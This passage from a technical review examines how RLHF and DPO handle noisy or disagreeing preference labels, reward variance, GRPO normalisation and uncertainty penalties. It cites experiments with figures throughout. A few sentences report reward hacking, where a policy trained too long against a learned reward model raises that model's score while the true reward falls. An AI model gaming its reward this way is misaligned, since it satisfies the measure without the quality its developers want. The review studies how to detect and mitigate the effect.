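Khorasani and colleagues assign the variation to prompts instead of responses. In their model, the chance of preferring the first response is $\sigma\big((r_1-r_2)/q(x)\big)$, where a larger scale $q(x)$ brings the vote closer to even. They also use the strength of each preference, $k$, from 1 to 3, as a margin by which the winner's implicit reward should exceed the loser's. With $u$ as the implicit reward gap, they compare two losses:

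$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{AO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{u}{q(x)}-k\right),\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{WR}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{u-k}{q(x)}\right)$$

In the advantage-only loss (AO), the scale $q$ changes the gap that the policy has to reach. If the margin $k$ and the scale $q$ are both 2, the target gap is 4. In the whole-residual loss (WR), the target stays at 2, and the scale determines how strongly the loss pushes the policy towards it. When the gap equals the margin, the WR weight on the pair is $1/(2q)$, which is 0.25 for a scale of 2 and 1 for a scale of 0.5.

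Estimating the scale separately for each prompt would require several comparisons whose margins conflict. For example, suppose annotators prefer A to B by 1, B to C by 1 and A to C by 3. No set of rewards produces exactly those gaps, so the scale could be estimated from the size of the mismatch relative to the model's scores. But in HelpSteer3, 22,112 of 22,756 training prompts have only one distinct pair of responses, and only 12 have several comparisons with conflicting margins.

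The researchers therefore train one small network to predict the scale from a representation of the prompt. They divide the prompts into five folds and train five pilot policies, each on four of the folds with a constant scale. They then use each pilot to compute the implicit reward gaps for the fold it wasn't trained on, because gaps on its training pairs would partly reflect memorisation. The network learns the scales between 0.5 and 2 that minimise the WR loss on these held-out gaps. The scale tends to rise where the pilots' gaps fall short of the margin. The researchers then freeze the network and train the final policy.

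They found that response length can distort this estimate. An implicit reward adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so a pair of 300-token responses can have three times the gap of a pair of 100-token responses with the same advantage per token. A prompt can therefore get a larger scale just because its responses vary more in length. The full method, ULNM-DPO-WR, divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens.

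On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 21.62% after ULNM-DPO-WR and 16.39% after DPO. The remaining comparisons help separate the effects of the scale and length normalisation. All four methods in this table use margins, and the HelpSteer3 figures are win rates against DPO on 800 prompts, with a Skywork reward model as the judge:

| Method | AlpacaEval | HelpSteer3 |
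|---|---|---|
| Margins only | 15.72% | 54.75% |
| Learned scale | 16.98% | 55.81% |
| Length normalisation | 17.83% | 56.56% |
| Learned scale and length normalisation | 21.62% | 65.31% |

On AlpacaEval, length normalisation adds 2.1 points without the learned scale and 4.6 points with it. The scale adds 1.3 points without length normalisation and 3.8 with it. Neither change adds much alone. Averaged over the cases with and without the other change, length normalisation adds somewhat more than the scale (3.4 points compared with 2.5).

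The split is uncertain because the policy with a learned scale but no length normalisation used a scale from 1-billion-parameter pilots, while the full method used 8-billion-parameter pilots. Each policy also comes from a single training run. Still, the learned scale probably helps when combined with length normalisation, because the full method beat the version with a constant scale in 57.7% of direct comparisons.

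Whether the scale measures disagreement is much less clear. Khorasani and colleagues warn that it may reflect task difficulty, unclear instructions or any other cause of error in the pilots. The main method uses only one combined label per pair, not individual annotators' labels. In an earlier version, the researchers trained the network to predict how much the annotators' labels varied. On held-out prompts, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual variation, or 0.027 when it was also given the responses. Yet the best policy trained with these scales beat DPO on 56% of one set of 400 prompts and 54% of another set of 800. A prompt-dependent scale can apparently improve training even when it contains almost no information about how much people disagree.

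### Disagreement among people and ignorance in the model

A reward model can also be unsure because it has seen too few similar examples. *RewardUQ* separates this ignorance from randomness in the labels by splitting the variance of a predicted label:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X]=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb E[Y\mid X,\theta]\big]}_{\text{ignorance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big]}_{\text{randomness in labels}}$$

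Here $X$ is a prompt with a pair of responses, $Y$ is the label, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the different reward models that would fit the data. If three such models estimate reward gaps of −2, 0 and 2, their preference probabilities are 0.119, 0.5 and 0.881, which average 0.5. The total variance of the label is 0.25, of which 0.097 comes from ignorance and 0.153 from label randomness. If all three models estimated a gap of zero, the average would still be 0.5, but none of the variance would come from ignorance.

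The spread of an ensemble is a poor detector of contested pairs, because with enough data on an evenly split population, every member would learn the same reward gap of zero. A Gaussian model's standard deviation is also an unreliable sign that a response is unlike anything in the training data, because the model has to extrapolate the standard deviation too.

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to measure ignorance:

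- An ensemble of 20 small networks, each of which reads the same language model's internal representation of a response.
- An ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust every layer of the language model.
- Dropout in a DPO-trained policy, which switches off random parts of the final representation 20 times and measures how much the implicit reward changes.
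- A Bayesian linear model, which computes how well the training data determine each weight in a single final layer.

Each method was trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench. A prediction counted as confident if the two responses' reward intervals didn't overlap. The scoring rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident mistakes. The Bayesian linear model did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback.

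The choice of starting model often mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian model and the ensemble of small networks improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model instead of a general Qwen 3 model. With the general model, the adapters and dropout did better because they can adjust the representation during training. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They deliberately left out policy training, so the comparison doesn't show which method would best prevent reward hacking.

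## Experiments on reinforcement learning speed and stability

Tests of reward models on fixed preference pairs don't measure how well the models would train a policy. Razin and colleagues trained policies with different reward models and found that reward variance predicted early progress better than accuracy did. But that result depends heavily on one artificial reward model and on a training method that preserves the size of reward gaps. GRPO, a popular alternative, rescales the gaps for each prompt, which can make noisy scores a bigger problem than low variance.

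### Six reward models for one policy

Razin and colleagues treated scores from a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They relabelled UltraFeedback with it, trained reward models on 80% of the prompts and kept the rest for reinforcement learning. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small model they had first fine-tuned on example answers.

Five reward models differed only in their training pairs. For one model, every pair consisted of the policy's own responses. For the others, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts had such pairs, and the rest kept UltraFeedback's original responses, which came from other models. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, so it ranked every pair correctly but barely separated the responses to those prompts. The researchers then put all the models' scores on a common scale:

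| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's own responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The experiments used RLOO to train the policy, which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Here it sampled two responses per prompt, so the size of an update depends on the gap between their rewards.

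Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.940. The accurate model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training with a learned reward model even worked better than training with ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could then fall, which is reward hacking.

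The negative correlation for accuracy comes from a single model, the artificial one. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses have a correlation of 0.999, so comparing these models can't show which of the two speeds up training. Only the artificial model separates them, and it is unusual because it scores half the prompts almost normally but gives nearly the same score to every response on the other half. Training with it is therefore a bit like discarding half the prompts.

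Repeats of the experiment gave weaker results. The correlation between variance and true reward was 0.409 with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, and 0.391 when a different reward model represented human judgement. It was only 0.259 when the researchers fine-tuned the small policy on UltraFeedback, though the five trained models had very similar variances in that repeat. With six reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The combined measure correlated with true reward much more strongly than variance alone in the first two repeats (0.892 and 0.732), but only slightly more strongly in the third (0.286).

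### High variance with low accuracy

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. One of these, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy and the lowest accuracy on the policies' own responses. As the theory predicts for high variance, the scores it gave rose the most during training. But training with it raised Pythia-1B's true reward by only 0.108, compared with 0.176 for the best of the four.

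The best reward model also depended on the policy. For a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, it was RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which scores 74.5 on RewardBench. A model that scores 90.9 did worse with that policy, but it did better than RM-Tulu-V2-8B with the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama. Developers should therefore compare reward models on their own policy's responses before choosing one.

### How GRPO rescales rewards

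Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to a prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the advantage.

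Suppose a group has two responses with scores of 0.50 and 0.51. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and 1. Scores of 0 and 1 would give the same advantages, and therefore the same update, because their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If an AI judge's scores change by 0.01 when it scores the same response again, the update from the scores of 0.50 and 0.51 may be based only on noise.

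GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores matters for the claim that low variance makes learning slow. Multiplying all the scores for a prompt by 0.001 has almost no effect on GRPO, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Training with GRPO should therefore be about as fast with the artificial model from the main experiment as with ArmoRM itself. Razin and colleagues didn't test this, and their theorem about slow training assumes that updates follow the gradient of the expected reward, whereas GRPO's division changes the updates.

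Variance can also be low because nearly all the responses get the same score, and then the division helps less. Suppose each response is either right or wrong and a share $p$ is right. The size of the average update is proportional to the variance, $p(1-p)$, without the division and to the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, with it, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a matching upper bound on the gradient. Other things being equal, the update when 1 response in 16 is right is 23% as large as when 8 in 16 are right without the division, and 48% as large with it. If no response is right, there is no update with or without the division.

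Low variance therefore still slows GRPO when good responses are rare, but not when the reward model merely gives similar scores to good and bad ones.

Razin and colleagues did run GRPO with the four public reward models. The gains below are in true reward:

| Reward model | Pythia 1B: variance | RLOO | GRPO | Llama 3.2 1B: variance | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 0.176 | 0.131 | 0.500 | 0.280 | 0.290 |
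| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 0.148 | 0.067 | 0.562 | 0.278 | 0.281 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 0.173 | 0.101 | 0.600 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.644 | 0.274 | 0.279 |

With GRPO, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain for both policies, although the differences for Llama are within the variation between runs. This is consistent with the idea that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards removes the advantage of large reward gaps. The evidence is weak because the four reward models also differ in accuracy and none has very low variance.

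### Training without the division

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains when dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores does harm. If each score is the response's true quality plus independent noise, the variance of the group's scores is roughly the variance in quality plus the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise then makes up 1% of the variance in scores on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and 80% on a prompt where that standard deviation is 0.05. The division gives both prompts the same variance, so the second has as much influence on training as the first.

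*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the noise in a prompt's normalised gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Normalising magnifies the useful signal and the noise on a prompt by the same factor, so no single prompt becomes less informative. It does harm when prompts are combined in a batch, because the noisiest ones get too much weight.

The same 2025 paper tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the score on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing it made little difference on maths problems, where the rewards are 0 or 1 and have no noise.

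Other tests on reasoning tasks gave broadly similar results. *Part I* (2025), which compared reinforcement learning techniques, found that removing the division helped when scores were tightly clustered, as on easy problems, but made little difference when they were spread out. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with a billion parameters gained 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs on school maths when both this division and a length correction were removed, but these gains are no larger than the usual difference between runs.

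But removing the division can also do serious harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Without the division, average accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.3%, and the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 76% to zero. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that the division can speed up training when prompts differ in variance. The proof assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out the noise that makes the division harmful in other settings.

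The division can also cause overconfidence in models that learn to state probabilities, such as judges trained to report vote shares. Suppose that 80% of people prefer response B, and a judge's two estimates are 75% and 85%. Both have the same expected Brier reward. But if an annotator chooses B, GRPO gives the higher estimate an advantage of 1 and the lower one −1, and if the annotator chooses A, these advantages are swapped. The higher estimate's average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training pushes the judge above 80%. Without the division, the rarer votes for A would produce larger updates, which would on average cancel the updates from votes for B. *AlphaBet* (2026) observed this kind of overconfidence in a model that forecasts events. The division made the model's probabilities worse but left its accuracy about the same.

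Removing the division is therefore worth trying in preference training when the reward model is noisy and its scores are close together, although most of the direct evidence for such reward models comes from one paper.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Another way to deal with unreliable scores is to lower the reward of responses that the reward model is unsure about. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for the penalty. Let $p(r)$ be the distribution of possible rewards for a response, such as the scores of an ensemble. An imaginary adversary can replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but must pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

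$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

To solve this, let $M=\mathbb E_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/M$. This $Q^*$ is $p$ with extra weight on low rewards. Substituting it in, the expression in braces becomes

$$-\beta\log M+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

The second term is never negative and is zero when $Q=Q^*$, so the effective reward is $-\beta\log M$. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\bar r$ and variance $s^2$, then $M=e^{-\bar r/\beta+s^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and

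$$\tilde r=\bar r-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty disappears and only the mean matters. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the exact formula gives the lowest reward possible under $p$, which for an ensemble is its lowest score.

Suppose three reward models score a response 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, with a variance of 0.36. With $\beta=1$, the mean-minus-variance formula gives 1.82, close to the 1.88 from the exact formula. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives 0.2, far below the lowest of the three scores, while the exact formula gives 1.51. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five, the estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

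The derivation supports the form of the penalty better than its size. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for RLHF's usual KL penalty, but acknowledge that the two need not match. They also show that a Bayesian argument without an adversary gives $\bar r+s^2/(2\beta)$, which rewards uncertainty, so the minus sign comes from a decision to guard against the worst case. The penalty affects training only if the rewards for some responses to a prompt are more uncertain than for others, because lowering all the rewards equally doesn't change how the responses compare.

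The paper has no experiments, but earlier work had tested penalties of this kind. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained small reward models on simulated preferences with 25% label noise, then optimised policies against ensembles of them. Ensembles prevented most reward hacking, and performance stayed close to its best even in PPO runs extended to 10,000 steps. Ensembles also helped when label noise was 35%.

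Ensembles can't detect mistakes that all their members share. If every reward model learned from annotators who favour long answers, the models would agree in overrating length, so the penalty would be small. As Hahami and colleagues note, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that ensembles can share such failures, and that taking the lowest score can work worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

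*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of uncertain scores instead of lowering them. In the paper's example, a reward model gives a good response a score of 8 and a wordy, repetitive one 20. The group's mean is 9, so GRPO gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one 1.66. The paper's method estimates how uncertain each score is and would shrink the bad response's advantage almost to zero. But it leaves the mean at 9, so the good response would still have a negative advantage. The experiments test how well the method identifies reliable scores, not whether it improves a policy.

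### Dropping responses on which judges disagree

A developer with two AI judges can also exclude responses on which the judges disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions. The judges scored each response against a list of criteria for that question. If their scores differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers replaced the response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group, which made its advantage zero.

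They also tested a confidence-weighted reward. It uses each judge's token probabilities to calculate an average score and the variance around it, and gives less weight to a judge whose probabilities are more spread out. These are the policies' scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations:

| Source of reward | Without dropping | With dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | – |
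| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.9 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, plain average | – | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence-weighted | 33.0 | 36.4 |

The untrained model scored 25.7. Averaging two judges did no better than using the better judge alone, but dropping about 5% of responses added 4.0 points for the first pair of judges. With the confidence-weighted reward, dropping responses added 3.4 points and gave the best score, 36.4. However, the policy trained with a plain average of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini scored 29.5 even with responses dropped, which was worse than with either judge alone.

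The results for different thresholds also suggest that much of the variation in scores is due to chance. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the first pair scored 31.4 with no responses dropped, 27.3 when the filter removed 2% of responses, 33.0 at 5%, 30.1 at 9% and 25.1 at 14%. Removing 2% of responses is unlikely to lower the score by four points when removing 5% raises it. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for differences between training runs. The researchers also chose the 30% threshold using HealthBench prompts.

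On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Liu and colleagues used separate questions to choose the threshold and trained each model five times. The full method scored 41.2% and the best single judge scored 40.6%, a difference they report as not significant. Filtering may help, but a single good judge does almost as well in this better-controlled test. The filter can also remove useful warnings, such as when only one of the two judges notices dangerous medical advice.

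### Label errors over repeated rounds of DPO

Developers often run DPO several times, with new responses from the latest policy in each round. That policy also becomes the reference policy for the next round, so mistakes can carry over. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds on Llama 3.2 3B with prompts from HH. After each round, a reward model called UltraRM scored the new responses, and the researchers reversed a share of the resulting labels at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy's responses to those of the fine-tuned starting model:

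| Flip rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the win rate by 1.4 points in the first round and 4.2 in the third. Flipping 30% lowered it by 5.2 and 10.7 points. At both flip rates, the win rate also fell between the second and third rounds, which is better evidence that errors build on each other than the widening gap is. Most labels were still right, so training should still have improved the policy, whereas the gap would also widen if the policy just learned less in every round. The drop is only about two points on these prompts, but on UltraFeedback prompts the win rate with 10% flips fell from 57.4% to 51.1%.

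This is more damage than the formula for DPO's solution would predict. Each round multiplies the previous policy by a factor that depends on that round's reward, so after three rounds

$$\pi_3(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,(r_1(x,y)+r_2(x,y)+r_3(x,y))/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r_t$ is the reward that the labels in round $t$ imply. If annotators make the same mistake in every round, the mistake grows as fast as the true preference. But independent errors partly cancel. Over three rounds, the true preference triples while random error grows only by a factor of about 1.7. The drop in round three may therefore come from the policy memorising individual wrong labels, or from early mistakes that made its later responses worse. A run with flips only in the first round would show how much damage carries over.

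Fu and Xue propose using a weighted average of the parameters of all earlier policies as the reference policy. With 10% of the labels flipped, this raised the final win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%. But it also raised the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% with no labels flipped, so most of the improvement isn't specific to label errors.

### Limits of simulated human judgement

ArmoRM and UltraRM always give the same label to a given pair of responses, so they have no self-inconsistency. Each is used as the only annotator, so there is also no annotator disagreement. By contrast, people changed their choice in about a third of comparisons in the retest of assistants with memory.

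Razin and colleagues' main result could change if people, rather than ArmoRM, labelled the preference data. People's labels tend to be noisier when both responses come from the same policy. ArmoRM labelled these pairs consistently, which allowed the reward model to learn large differences in reward between the two responses. If human votes were split, these differences would be smaller, and the reward model trained only on the policy's own responses might no longer have the highest reward variance.

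The random flips in Fu and Xue's experiment add noise, but stochastic errors like those in Gao and colleagues' experiments would be more realistic. A simulation could also use several annotators with different rewards and measure the policy's average reward across them.
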